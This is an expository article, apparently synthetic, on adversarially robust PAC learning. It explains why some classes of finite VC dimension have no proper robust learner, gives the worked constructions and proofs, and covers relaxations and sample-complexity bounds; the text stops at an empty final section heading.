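# Proper adversarially robust PAC learning and the relaxations that make VC classes learnable

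## What does it mean to learn a robust classifier, and to learn it properly?

Adversarially robust learning means finding a classifier that labels a test point correctly even after an opponent has altered the point within agreed limits. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that for some families of classifiers that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense, no learner that must choose its classifier from the family can learn robustly.

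The training examples are drawn at random and not tampered with, and the opponent changes only the inputs that the classifier receives once it is in use. The usual example is image classification, where shifting each pixel by an amount too small to notice can change the label that a deep network assigns. The theory is mostly about how many examples a learner needs, and whether any number is enough, rather than about computing time.

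### Ordinary learning

The baseline is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown distribution $\mathcal D$ generates labelled points $(x,y)$, where $x$ lies in a space $\mathcal X$ and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The learner sees a sample $S$ of $m$ independent draws and outputs a classifier $h$, whose risk is the probability $\Pr[h(x)\neq y]$ of an error on a fresh draw. No learner can guarantee low risk on every problem, so we fix a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, which is a set of classifiers, and compare the learner's risk with the best risk in $\mathcal H$. The class is PAC learnable if some learner has, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a finite sample size at which, for every distribution, its risk exceeds the best risk in $\mathcal H$ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

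Thresholds on a line are a simple example. Let $h_a(x)=+1$ for $x<a$ and $-1$ for $x\ge a$, and let $\mathcal H$ contain one such classifier for every real $a$. Suppose some true threshold $a^*$ makes no errors. A learner that returns any threshold fitting the sample $S$ is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the rule that outputs a member of $\mathcal H$ with the fewest errors on $S$. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves that this learner works by considering a strip of probability $\varepsilon$ on each side of $a^*$. The risk can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if one of the strips contains no training point, and a given strip is empty with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. So $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to keep the risk at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$,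 that is 74 examples.

This class is easy to learn even though it is infinite, so we measure a class by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, rather than by its size. A class shatters a finite set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of that set, and the VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no $h_a$ labels the left point $-1$ and the right point $+1$, so $d=1$. For axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, $d=4$.

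By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when $d$ is finite, and then ERM learns it. The number of examples required is of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. It drops to at most order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ in the realizable case, where some member of $\mathcal H$ has zero risk. (The agnostic case is the one without that assumption.)

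The proof goes through uniform convergence: with enough data, training loss is within $\varepsilon/2$ of expected loss for all hypotheses in $\mathcal H$ at once. Write $L_S$ for training loss and $L_{\mathcal D}$ for expected loss. If $h_S$ minimises $L_S$, then for any rival $h$ in $\mathcal H$

$$L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)\;\le\; L_S(h_S)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\le\; L_S(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\le\; L_{\mathcal D}(h)+\varepsilon .$$

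The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because $h_S$ is a minimiser. The same argument works for any loss for which uniform convergence holds.

Uniform convergence over an infinite class may sound too good to be true. What makes it possible is Sauer's lemma, which Shelah and Perles also proved. On $m$ points, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$$

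different labellings, and this is at most $(em/d)^d$ once $m>d+1$. Thresholds, for instance, produce 11 of the 1,024 conceivable labellings of ten distinct points. To get from here to uniform convergence, one compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Only the behaviour of $\mathcal H$ on those $2m$ points matters. For any one pattern of behaviour, the chance of a large gap between the two samples shrinks exponentially in $m$, while the number of patterns grows only polynomially, so for large $m$ a large gap is unlikely for any of them.

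### Adding an adversary

The perturbation set $\mathcal U(x)$ contains all the points that the adversary may substitute for $x$ at test time, for example a ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The learner knows $\mathcal U$. In the general theory these sets can have any shape or size, so long as none is empty. The worst-case robust loss is 1 if the classifier errs anywhere in $\mathcal U(x)$ and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is the robust risk:

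$$\ell_{\mathcal U}(h;(x,y))=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h(z)\neq y \text{ for at least one } z\in\mathcal U(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\mathcal U}(h)=\mathbb E\big[\ell_{\mathcal U}(h;(x,y))\big],$$

with the expectation over draws of $(x,y)$ from $\mathcal D$.

Setting $\mathcal U(x)=\{x\}$ gives back ordinary learning. The natural counterpart of ERM is robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, which outputs a hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ with the least average robust loss on the sample:

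$$\mathrm{RERM}(S)\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\frac1m\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell_{\mathcal U}(h;(x,y)).$$

Write $R^*_{\mathcal U}$ for the lowest robust risk in $\mathcal H$ (strictly, the infimum). A learner robustly learns $\mathcal H$ in the agnostic setting if, from some finite sample size on and for every distribution, its output $\hat h$ satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal U}(\hat h)\;\le\;R^*_{\mathcal U}+\varepsilon$$

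with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the realizable setting some $h^*$ in $\mathcal H$ has zero robust risk, and the learner must get its own robust risk below $\varepsilon$. That is a heavier assumption than ordinary realizability, since $h^*$ must keep the correct label across the whole of $\mathcal U(x)$ for essentially every $x$ that occurs.

A proper learner must output a member of $\mathcal H$, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote over several members. (*Understanding Machine Learning* also calls improper learning "representation independent".) ERM and RERM are both proper. The distinction rarely matters in ordinary learning, because ERM already succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension. With an adversary, it can determine whether a class is learnable. Montasser and colleagues exhibited a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner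 can robustly learn, even in the realizable setting. Improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, and two recent preprints show that they need no more data than ordinary PAC learners, up to constants. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves this for the realizable setting, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves it for both the realizable and agnostic settings.

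### Four points on a line

Take thresholds again, with $\mathcal U(x)=[x-r,\,x+r]$ and $r=1$. The sample has positive points at 0 and 2 and negative points at 3 and 6. Compare $h_{2.5}$ with $h_4$:

| Point | Label | $\mathcal U(x)$ | $h_{2.5}$, ordinary loss | $h_{2.5}$, robust loss | $h_4$, ordinary loss | $h_4$, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | [1, 3] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
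| 3 | −1 | [2, 4] | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | [5, 7] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Robust loss reverses the ranking of the two thresholds. $h_{2.5}$ fits the data perfectly, but it cuts between two points less than $2r$ apart, and the adversary can push either of them across. $h_4$ misclassifies the point at 3 but classifies the other three correctly under every allowed perturbation. Every threshold with zero ordinary training loss lies in $(2,3]$ and has robust training loss 1/2. RERM instead returns a threshold in $(1,2]$ or $(3,5]$, where both losses are 1/4. No classifier of any kind can have robust training loss below 1/4, because $[1,3]$ and $[2,4]$ overlap and need opposite labels. If the negative point were at 4.5 instead of 3, these intervals would no longer overlap, and any threshold in $(3,3.5]$ would have zero robust loss.

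For thresholds, RERM also generalises from the sample to the distribution. The adversary's best move against $h_a$ is always to shift a positive point right by $r$ and a negative point left by $r$. The robust loss at $(x,y)$ therefore equals the ordinary loss at $(x+yr,\,y)$, so robust learning of thresholds is ordinary learning on shifted data.

### From training loss to expected loss

Most classes offer no such shortcut. The standard route to a guarantee uses the robust loss class, which contains one function for each hypothesis:

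$$\mathcal L^{\mathcal U}_{\mathcal H}=\big\{(x,y)\mapsto \ell_{\mathcal U}(h;(x,y)) : h\in\mathcal H\big\}.$$

These functions take the values 0 and 1, so their class has its own VC dimension. If that dimension is finite, Sauer's lemma limits the number of loss patterns on a sample, and training robust loss converges uniformly to expected robust loss. The three-step inequality above then holds with robust loss in place of ordinary loss, so RERM learns $\mathcal H$ with a sample size that grows linearly in the VC dimension of the robust loss class. Montasser and colleagues treat the finiteness of this dimension as the easy sufficient condition, a consequence of Vapnik's general theory of learning.

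The condition concerns the loss class, not $\mathcal H$. In ordinary learning the two have the same VC dimension, because once the labels are fixed, the pattern of errors is the pattern of predictions with some signs flipped. A robust loss, however, depends on $h$ over the whole of $\mathcal U(x)$, which may contain infinitely many points outside the sample. Two hypotheses can therefore agree on every training point and still differ in robust loss on all of them. Sauer's lemma applied to $\mathcal H$ does not bound the number of robust loss patterns on the sample, and the VC dimension of the robust loss class can exceed $d$ by any amount. The condition is also not necessary, since a different learner may succeed where uniform convergence fails.

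VC dimension in this form only makes sense for two-valued functions. Some substitutes for the worst-case loss are real-valued, such as the share of perturbations on which $h$ errs, and for these the tool is Rademacher complexity. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, rely on it throughout. For a class $\mathcal F$ of loss functions and a sample of $m$ examples, the empirical version is

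$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_m(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(x_i,y_i)\Big],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It measures how well some member of $\mathcal F$ can match pure noise. A single function scores 0. A two-valued class that shatters the sample scores 1/2, because for any signs it has a member equal to 1 exactly where the sign is plus. If all losses lie between 0 and $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

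$$\big|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\big|\;\le\;2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_m(\mathcal F)+O\!\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The Rademacher complexity of a two-valued class of VC dimension $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d\ln(m/d)/m}$, which goes to zero as the sample size $m$ grows. ERM works for a new loss if the Rademacher complexity of its loss class also goes to zero.

### Why stay inside the class?

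Proper learning matters even if improper learners succeed, mainly because practice already resembles it. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence so far, fits a fixed model family to the training examples and to adversarial perturbations of them. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) as its formalization, though the match is loose. In practice, one runs known attacks on each training point and penalises the model when an attack succeeds, so a new attack may still get through, as Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) point out in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. Even with better attacks, though, the search would stay within the model family. Montasser and colleagues took up the question partly because earlier experiments had found that robust error generalises worse than ordinary error. Those experiments are consistent with the worry about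 proper learning but don't show that properness is the cause.

A single model is also simpler to store and run. Montasser's improper learner calls RERM on the order of $d^*$ times and takes a majority vote over the results. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when points and hypotheses swap roles. It is at most $2^{d+1}-1$, and some classes reach that bound. For such a class with $d=10$, the learner would need 2,047 models, up to a constant factor, and would have to run all of them on every input. Halfspaces need far fewer models because $d^*=d$.

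Membership in $\mathcal H$ can also provide guarantees. Lange and colleagues discuss a well-known algorithm for Gaussian data that matches the accuracy of the best classifier whose decision boundary stays away from most of the data. However, the algorithm outputs the sign of a polynomial, and the boundary of such a function can run close to a constant fraction of the data, so the returned classifier may not be robust. A learner restricted to the robust class would avoid this problem.

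### Changing the loss or changing the benchmark

Some classes cannot be learned properly in the worst-case problem, so learning them properly requires relaxing it. Raman and colleagues group the relaxations by whether they change the loss or the benchmark that the learner must match.

Relaxing the loss changes both sides of the guarantee, because the learner's classifier and the classifiers it is compared with are all evaluated under the relaxed loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training is brittle and worst-case robustness overly conservative, so one should aim for robustness to most perturbations rather than all. Defining "most" requires a perturbation measure $\mu$, a probability distribution over perturbations. In the four-point example, let $\mu$ be uniform on each interval. Then $h_{2.5}$ errs on a quarter of the perturbations of the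 point at 2 (those from 2.5 to 3) and on a quarter of those of the point at 3 (from 2 to 2.5). If the loss counts a point as correct whenever the classifier errs on at most a 0.3 share of its perturbations, both points count as correct, and the training loss of $h_{2.5}$ falls from 1/2 to 0.

Changing the benchmark leaves the learner's own test alone. The learner still faces every perturbation in $\mathcal U(x)$, but its rivals in $\mathcal H$ face a larger set $\mathcal V(x)\supseteq\mathcal U(x)$:

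$$R_{\mathcal U}(\hat h)\;\le\;R^*_{\mathcal V}+\varepsilon ,$$

where $R^*_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest robust risk in $\mathcal H$ when the adversary may use all of $\mathcal V(x)$.

For balls, the learner is evaluated at radius $r$ and the benchmark at radius $(1+\gamma)r$, where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. Suppose the distribution is uniform on the four points. At radius 1, the best threshold has robust risk 1/4 and $h_{2.5}$ has robust risk 1/2, so $h_{2.5}$ is not good enough for small $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=1$, the benchmark's radius is 2, where no threshold has robust risk below 1/2, so $h_{2.5}$, still evaluated at radius 1, is good enough.

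VC classes are properly learnable under either relaxation, but the guarantees differ. Under a relaxed loss, a point can count as correct even if the learned classifier errs on some of its perturbations. The other relaxation still counts every perturbation in $\mathcal U(x)$, but compares the learner with the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ against a larger perturbation set. That bound is useful only if some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ does well against the larger set.

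## Why is finite VC dimension not enough for a proper robust learner?

An adversary picks the point after the learner has settled on a classifier. So a class can look very simple on every set of points fixed in advance and still contain classifiers that make errors in a huge number of different places. Montasser and colleagues constructed such a class and proved, mostly by counting, that no proper learner can robustly learn it.

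### Private error points

In Euclidean space, let $\mathcal U(x)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be centres far enough apart that their balls do not overlap. The class has one hypothesis $h_b$ for each string $b$ of $m$ bits. For each $i$ with $b_i=1$, we assign $h_b$ a point in $\mathcal U(x_i)$, other than $x_i$, that is not assigned to any other hypothesis. Each ball has infinitely many points, so there are enough for every hypothesis. Then $h_b$ labels its assigned points $-1$ and all other points $+1$.

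With two centres the class has four members. Let $p$ and $p'$ be private points in the ball around $x_1$, and $q$ and $q'$ private points in the ball around $x_2$:

| Hypothesis | Answers −1 at | Robust loss at $(x_1,+1)$ | Robust loss at $(x_2,+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| $h_{10}$ | $p$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_{01}$ | $q$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_{11}$ | $p'$ and $q'$ | 1 | 1 |

The VC dimension is 1 for every $m$. A private point can get either label, so the class shatters single points. To shatter a pair, it would need one hypothesis that labels the pair $(-1,-1)$ and another that labels it $(-1,+1)$. Both would label the first point $-1$, but at most one hypothesis in the class labels any given point $-1$, so the class shatters no pair.

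The robust loss of $h_b$ at $(x_i,+1)$ is $b_i$, and $b$ ranges over all strings, so the robust loss class shatters all $m$ centres and has VC dimension at least $m$. With ten centres, for example, the class produces all 1,024 patterns of robust loss, even though every hypothesis labels every centre $+1$.

Finite VC dimension is not enough for a proper robust learner because the adversary can choose its perturbation after seeing the hypothesis. For example, it can use $p$ against $h_{10}$ and $p'$ against $h_{11}$. If it had to choose a single replacement $\phi(x)$ in $\mathcal U(x)$ for each $x$ before knowing the hypothesis, then, as Montasser points out in his 2026 preprint, the error sets $\{(x,y):h(\phi(x))\neq y\}$ would form a class of VC dimension at most $d$, and the ordinary theory would apply.

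RERM can fail on this class. Let the data be uniform on the $m$ centres, all with label $+1$, and suppose the sample misses half of them. RERM may return the hypothesis with $b_i=0$ at every centre in the sample and $b_i=1$ at every other centre, which has zero robust training loss but a robust risk of 1/2. However, the class also contains $h_{00\dots0}$, which predicts $+1$ everywhere, and a proper learner could return it without looking at the data. To make every proper learner fail, Montasser and colleagues had to remove this hypothesis and any close to it from the class.

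### Three balls and one example

The smallest case has three disjoint balls, with centres $x_1,x_2,x_3$, and three hypotheses. Hypothesis $h_i$ assigns $-1$ to one point in the ball around $x_i$ and $+1$ to every other point, so it is robustly correct on the other two balls and fails on this one. The data distribution is uniform on two of the three centres, both with label $+1$. The learner knows everything except which two centres these are. If $x_i$ is the unused centre, $h_i$ has zero robust error, so a perfect hypothesis always exists.

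The learner gets one example. Say it is $x_1$. If all three pairs were equally likely beforehand, then $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3\}$ are equally likely now, and the robust risks are as follows:

| Learner returns | Data on $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | Data on $\{x_1,x_3\}$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $h_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The learner should not return $h_1$, since it fails on the example just seen. That leaves $h_2$ and $h_3$, each of which fails on a different unseen ball. The sample gives no reason to prefer either, and choosing at random doesn't help. The same table applies, with the indices changed, when the example is $x_2$ or $x_3$. So the expected robust risk of every proper learner, averaged over the three pairs, is at least 1/4.

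A learner can do better than that on one pair, but only by doing worse on another. For example, the rule "return $h_3$, unless the example is $x_3$, in which case return $h_1$" is always right on $\{x_1,x_2\}$. On $\{x_1,x_3\}$ it always returns a hypothesis that fails on one of the two centres, so its risk is 1/2. On $\{x_2,x_3\}$ it does so half the time, so its expected risk is 1/4. The average over the three pairs is again 1/4. Every rule has an expected risk of at least 1/4 on at least one pair.

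All three hypotheses have zero ordinary risk, because they all answer $+1$ at all the centres. The labels are known in advance to be $+1$, and the only unknown is where the data lie. The learner wouldn't need this information if it could output a classifier outside the class. The constant classifier $+1$ has zero robust risk on every pair, and so does a majority vote over $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, since at most one of them is wrong at any point.

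### From one example to m examples

A learner could solve the three-ball problem with a few more examples. Once both centres are in the sample, only one hypothesis fits, and each further example halves the chance that a centre is still missing. The construction therefore needs more balls to defeat a learner that sees $m$ examples.

Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ centres. They build the class as before, with one hypothesis for each string of $3m$ bits, and keep only the hypotheses whose strings have exactly $m$ ones. Each hypothesis in the resulting class $\mathcal H_m$ is robustly correct on $2m$ of the balls and fails on the other $m$. Dropping hypotheses cannot raise the VC dimension, which is still 1. The data are uniform on a hidden set $T$ of $2m$ centres, all with label $+1$, so the hypothesis that fails on exactly the other $m$ centres has zero robust risk.

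Their lemma states that for every proper learner there is a choice of $T$ for which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the $m$ examples.

To prove it, draw $T$ at random from all sets of $2m$ centres and then fix a sample $S$. It contains $k$ distinct centres, where $k\le m$. Given $S$, the hidden set is equally likely to be any set of $2m$ centres that includes those $k$. The learner's output $\hat h$ fails on some set $F$ of $m$ centres. If a centre in $F$ is in the sample, it certainly belongs to $T$. If it is not, it belongs to $T$ with probability

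$$\frac{2m-k}{3m-k}\;\ge\;\frac12 ,$$

because $2m-k$ of the $3m-k$ unseen centres are in $T$. (The fraction falls as $k$ grows and reaches 1/2 at $k=m$.) The expected robust risk given $S$ is therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[R_{\mathcal U}(\hat h)\,\big|\,S\big]=\frac1{2m}\sum_{x\in F}\Pr[x\in T\mid S]\;\ge\;\frac1{2m}\cdot m\cdot\frac12=\frac14 .$$

This holds for every sample, so it also holds on average over samples and hidden sets. Some particular $T$ must then give an expected robust risk of at least 1/4. For that $T$, let $q$ be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is never more than 1, so

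$$\frac14\;\le\; q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot\frac18 ,$$

which rearranges to $q\ge 1/7$. The constant is not the best possible. No member of $\mathcal H_m$ has robust risk above 1/2 on these distributions, and putting 1/2 in place of 1 in the last step gives $q\ge1/3$.

### One class for every sample size

Each $\mathcal H_m$ is too hard to learn from $m$ examples, but it is finite, and in the realizable setting RERM learns it to any fixed accuracy from a number of examples proportional to $m$. A class that cannot be learned from any finite number of examples has to contain every $\mathcal H_m$.

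So each $m$ gets its own block of $3m$ centres, with every ball disjoint from all the others, and $\mathcal H_m$ is built on block $m$. The union of these classes would not work as it stands, because a hypothesis built on block 5 outputs $+1$ throughout the balls of block 7 and would have robust risk 0 on data from block 7. Montasser and colleagues therefore change each hypothesis in $\mathcal H_m$ so that it outputs $-1$ at the centres of all other blocks. When the data come from block $m$, a hypothesis from any other block then has robust risk 1, so the learner does best by choosing from $\mathcal H_m$, where the lemma applies.

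Each hypothesis now answers $-1$ at infinitely many points, so the VC dimension needs a fresh look. Three observations show that it is still 1:

- Only one hypothesis answers $-1$ at a private point, so the union shatters no pair that includes a private point.
- Two centres in the same block always get the same label. Two centres in different blocks never both get $+1$, because only members of $\mathcal H_m$ answer $+1$ at the centres of block $m$, and no hypothesis belongs to two blocks.
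- Every other point gets $+1$ from every hypothesis.

(The published proof goes through six kinds of pair and skips one, a centre together with a private point from the same block. The labelling $(-1,-1)$ never occurs there, so the result stands.)

Let $\varepsilon=1/8$ and $\delta<1/7$. For every proper learner and sample size $m$, some realizable distribution on block $m$ leaves the learner's robust risk above $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $\delta$. This class of VC dimension 1 therefore has no proper robust learner, even in the realizable setting, which proves the theorem.

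The result applies to every proper learner, not just RERM, because the proof uses only the fact that the learner's output belongs to the class. The learner may have unlimited computing time, choose at random, minimise a smoother surrogate for the robust loss, or add a regularisation term. It may even know the whole family of hard distributions, as in the three-ball game. None of this helps, since every member of the class fails on at least $m$ of the $3m$ centres in block $m$. Hanneke and Shaeiri restate the theorem in this strong form.

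PAC learning requires one sample size that is large enough for every distribution, and the theorem shows that none exists for proper learners. A proper learner can still succeed on any single hard distribution given enough data, because each one is supported on only $2m$ points. Once the sample includes all of them, RERM makes no robust errors.

Montasser's 2026 preprint shows how much of the difficulty comes from having to name a single hypothesis. Let $h_S$ be the output of RERM on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples, in the realizable setting. For every class of VC dimension $d$ and all perturbation sets,

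$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\Pr_S\big[h_S(z)\neq y\big]\Big]=\tilde O\!\left(\frac dn\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Here the perturbation $z$ is fixed before the sample is drawn, and the chance that RERM errs at it goes to zero. The expected robust risk of $h_S$ has the two operations the other way round:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_S\big[h_S(z)\neq y\text{ for some }z\in\mathcal U(x)\big]\Big].$$

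By the 2019 theorem, this quantity need not go to zero at any rate that holds for all distributions. In $\mathcal H_{10}$, each ball contains about ten million private points. RERMs trained on different samples can all fail in the same ball, each at a different point.

### What the argument relies on

When the perturbation sets are ordinary balls, the construction depends on isolated errors. If a hypothesis fails on a ball around a centre in its own block, it misclassifies exactly one point of that ball. Random sampling inside the ball would almost never find that point, but the worst-case loss is the same as if the hypothesis were wrong on the whole ball. A classifier with a smooth decision boundary has no isolated errors, because wherever it errs, it also errs on a small region nearby.

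Each ball in $\mathcal H_m$ must also contain $\binom{3m-1}{m-1}$ private points, a number that grows exponentially with $m$. If no perturbation set may contain more than $k$ points, the construction therefore works only for $m$ up to the order of $\log k$. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the sample size a proper learner needs sometimes grows at least on the order of $\log k$, whatever the VC dimension.

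Finally, the class must exclude the all-positive classifier. No hypothesis in the class labels a whole ball $-1$, so every hypothesis has robust loss 1 on every negative example. The all-positive classifier has robust loss 0 on every positive example, so if it were in the class, it would minimise robust loss for every distribution, and a proper learner could return it without seeing any data. Adding it would raise the VC dimension only to 2, since two centres from different blocks could then both be labelled $+1$. One extra hypothesis would thus make a class with no proper robust learner trivial to learn. This cannot happen in ordinary PAC learning, where every subclass of a learnable class is learnable.

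A fair objection is that nobody would train a classifier from such a class. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network architecture of practical interest has the same gap between proper and improper learning. There is an answer for a much simpler natural class.

### Linear classifiers can fail too

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, proved the same failure for linear classifiers whose decision boundary lies within a distance $W$ of the origin, in any dimension above one. They compare the bound $W$ to the regularisation terms common in practical optimisation. Here the class is natural and only the perturbation sets are contrived.

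In the plane, let $W=1$ and draw a circle of radius 1.1 around the origin. Every line within distance 1 of the origin crosses this circle, so every classifier in the class labels some point on it $+1$. If the line is at distance exactly 1 and its positive side faces away from the origin, the arc labeled $+1$ is only about 49 degrees. Divide the circle into three arcs of 120 degrees and pick a data point with label $-1$ on each. Let each point's perturbation set be the whole arc it lies on. Every classifier in the class then fails on at least one of the three points, and for each point some classifier fails only on that one. This is the three-ball problem with the signs reversed, and no classifier has an isolated error.

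For $m$ examples the construction needs more pieces. Take a sphere of radius $(1+\beta)W$, with $\beta$ small. If a classifier's boundary touches the inner sphere of radius $W$ and its positive side faces outwards, it answers $+1$ only on a cap of the outer sphere, made up of the points within

$$W\sqrt{2\beta(1+\beta)}$$

of the cap's middle. The caps shrink to nothing as $\beta$ goes to zero. For small enough $\beta$, one can therefore cut the outer sphere into $\binom{3m}{m}$ cells, each with room for a whole cap. That is one cell $Z_A$ for every set $A$ of $m$ indices out of $1,\dots,3m$. The perturbation set of the data point $x_i$ is the union of all the cells whose index set includes $i$:

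$$\mathcal U(x_i)=\bigcup_{A\ni i}Z_A .$$

A classifier that outputs $+1$ anywhere in $Z_A$ fails at all $m$ points with an index in $A$. Every classifier in the class outputs $+1$ somewhere on the sphere, so each fails on at least $m$ of the $3m$ points. For each $A$, the classifier whose cap fits inside $Z_A$ fails on exactly those $m$ points. If the data lies on a hidden set of $2m$ points, the earlier averaging argument again gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

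Spheres with different values of $\beta$ do not meet, so each sample size $m$ can have its own sphere, and one family of perturbation sets defeats the learner at every sample size without joining classes. The bound $W$ serves the same purpose as the absence of the all-positive classifier did before. Without the bound, a learner could choose a line far from the origin and answer $-1$ on the entire sphere.

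Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate their theorem for "any learning algorithm" in the body of the paper, but the result concerns proper learners, as their introduction says. An improper learner could output the constant classifier $-1$, which lies outside the class and has zero robust risk on all of these distributions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbation sets are combinatorial and unlikely to resemble any that matter in practice. For $m=2$ in the plane, the construction divides the circle into 15 arcs, and each perturbation set is a union of five arcs that need not touch. For $m=10$ there are about 30 million cells. Still, the theorem shows that even a natural class with finite VC dimension, such as the bounded linear classifiers, can have no proper robust learner for some perturbation sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave open which pairs of class and perturbation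 sets allow proper robust learning. Linear classifiers with ordinary balls of a fixed radius are one such pair, and RERM learns them from about as many examples as ordinary learning needs.

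## When does minimising robust training error generalise?

RERM learns linear classifiers when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls, because the robust loss class then has finite VC dimension. Such guarantees require assumptions about the perturbations as well as about $\mathcal H$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that the dimension of the robust loss class is usually hard to bound, and that bounds exist only for rather special pairs of hypothesis class and perturbation set.

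### Finitely many perturbations

If no perturbation set contains more than $k$ points, the robust loss class has VC dimension of order $d\log k$. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022) proves this bound. The paper models the learner and the adversary as players in a zero-sum game, but the bound needs only Sauer's lemma.

Take $m$ labelled examples. Their perturbation sets contain at most $mk$ points between them, and the robust loss of $h$ at $(x_i,y_i)$ depends only on the labels that $h$ gives to the points in $\mathcal U(x_i)$. So two hypotheses that agree on all $mk$ points have the same robust loss on every example. By Sauer's lemma, $\mathcal H$ produces at most $(emk/d)^d$ labellings of those points. To shatter the $m$ examples, the robust loss class needs $2^m$ different patterns, which requires

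$$2^m\le\Big(\frac{emk}{d}\Big)^{d},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\le d\,\log_2\frac{emk}{d}.$$

Here $m$ appears on both sides, but the logarithm grows so slowly that the inequality still limits it, to at most $2d\log_2 k+3.1d$.

For $d=10$ and $k=100$, the inequality holds at $m=116$, where the right-hand side is 116.2, and fails at $m=117$. The robust loss class therefore shatters at most 116 points, compared with 10 without an adversary. Using the exact sum in Sauer's lemma lowers the limit to 112. Increasing $k$ from 100 to 10,000 only raises the limit from 116 to 189. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, quote the bound as $d\log k$ with no constant. This must be an order of growth, because at $k=1$ the formula gives zero but the dimension is $d$.

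In the realizable setting, a single run of RERM then needs about $d\log(k)/\varepsilon$ examples, up to other logarithmic factors. Montasser points out that his improper learner removes the $\log k$ factor but calls RERM many times.

The construction of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that a proper learner cannot always avoid that factor. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) had already given an example with a much more ordinary adversary, in which the dimension of the robust loss class grows like $\log k$. The inputs are points with $m$ integer coordinates, and the adversary may change every coordinate by at most 1, so $k=3^m$. For each point $u$ the class has one hypothesis $h_u$, which answers $+1$ at $u$ and $-1$ everywhere else. The class has VC dimension 1. Let $x_i$ have $-1$ in position $i$ and $+1$ in all other positions,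 and give every $x_i$ the label $-1$. If all coordinates of $u$ are 0 or 1, the adversary can reach $u$ from $x_i$ exactly when $u_i=0$. The $2^m$ choices of $u$ therefore produce all $2^m$ patterns of robust loss on the $m$ examples, and $m=\log_3 k$.

A proper learner can still learn this class easily by picking $u$ at random from a large collection of widely spaced points. The positive examples don't affect the comparison between hypotheses, because every hypothesis has robust loss 1 on all of them. Only a small share of the negative examples can be close to a random $u$. So a large robust loss class prevents uniform convergence, but a proper learner may still succeed.

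Every perturbation set is finite on a digital computer, but $k$ can be so large that finiteness doesn't settle the question in practice. A colour image of $32\times32$ pixels consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 255. If the adversary may change each value by up to 8 steps, $k$ can reach $17^{3072}$, and $\log_2 k$ is about 12,600. The bound on the dimension of the robust loss class is then about 12,600 times $d$, or about 39 million for linear classifiers on such images, where $d=3{,}073$.

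### Linear classifiers and norm balls

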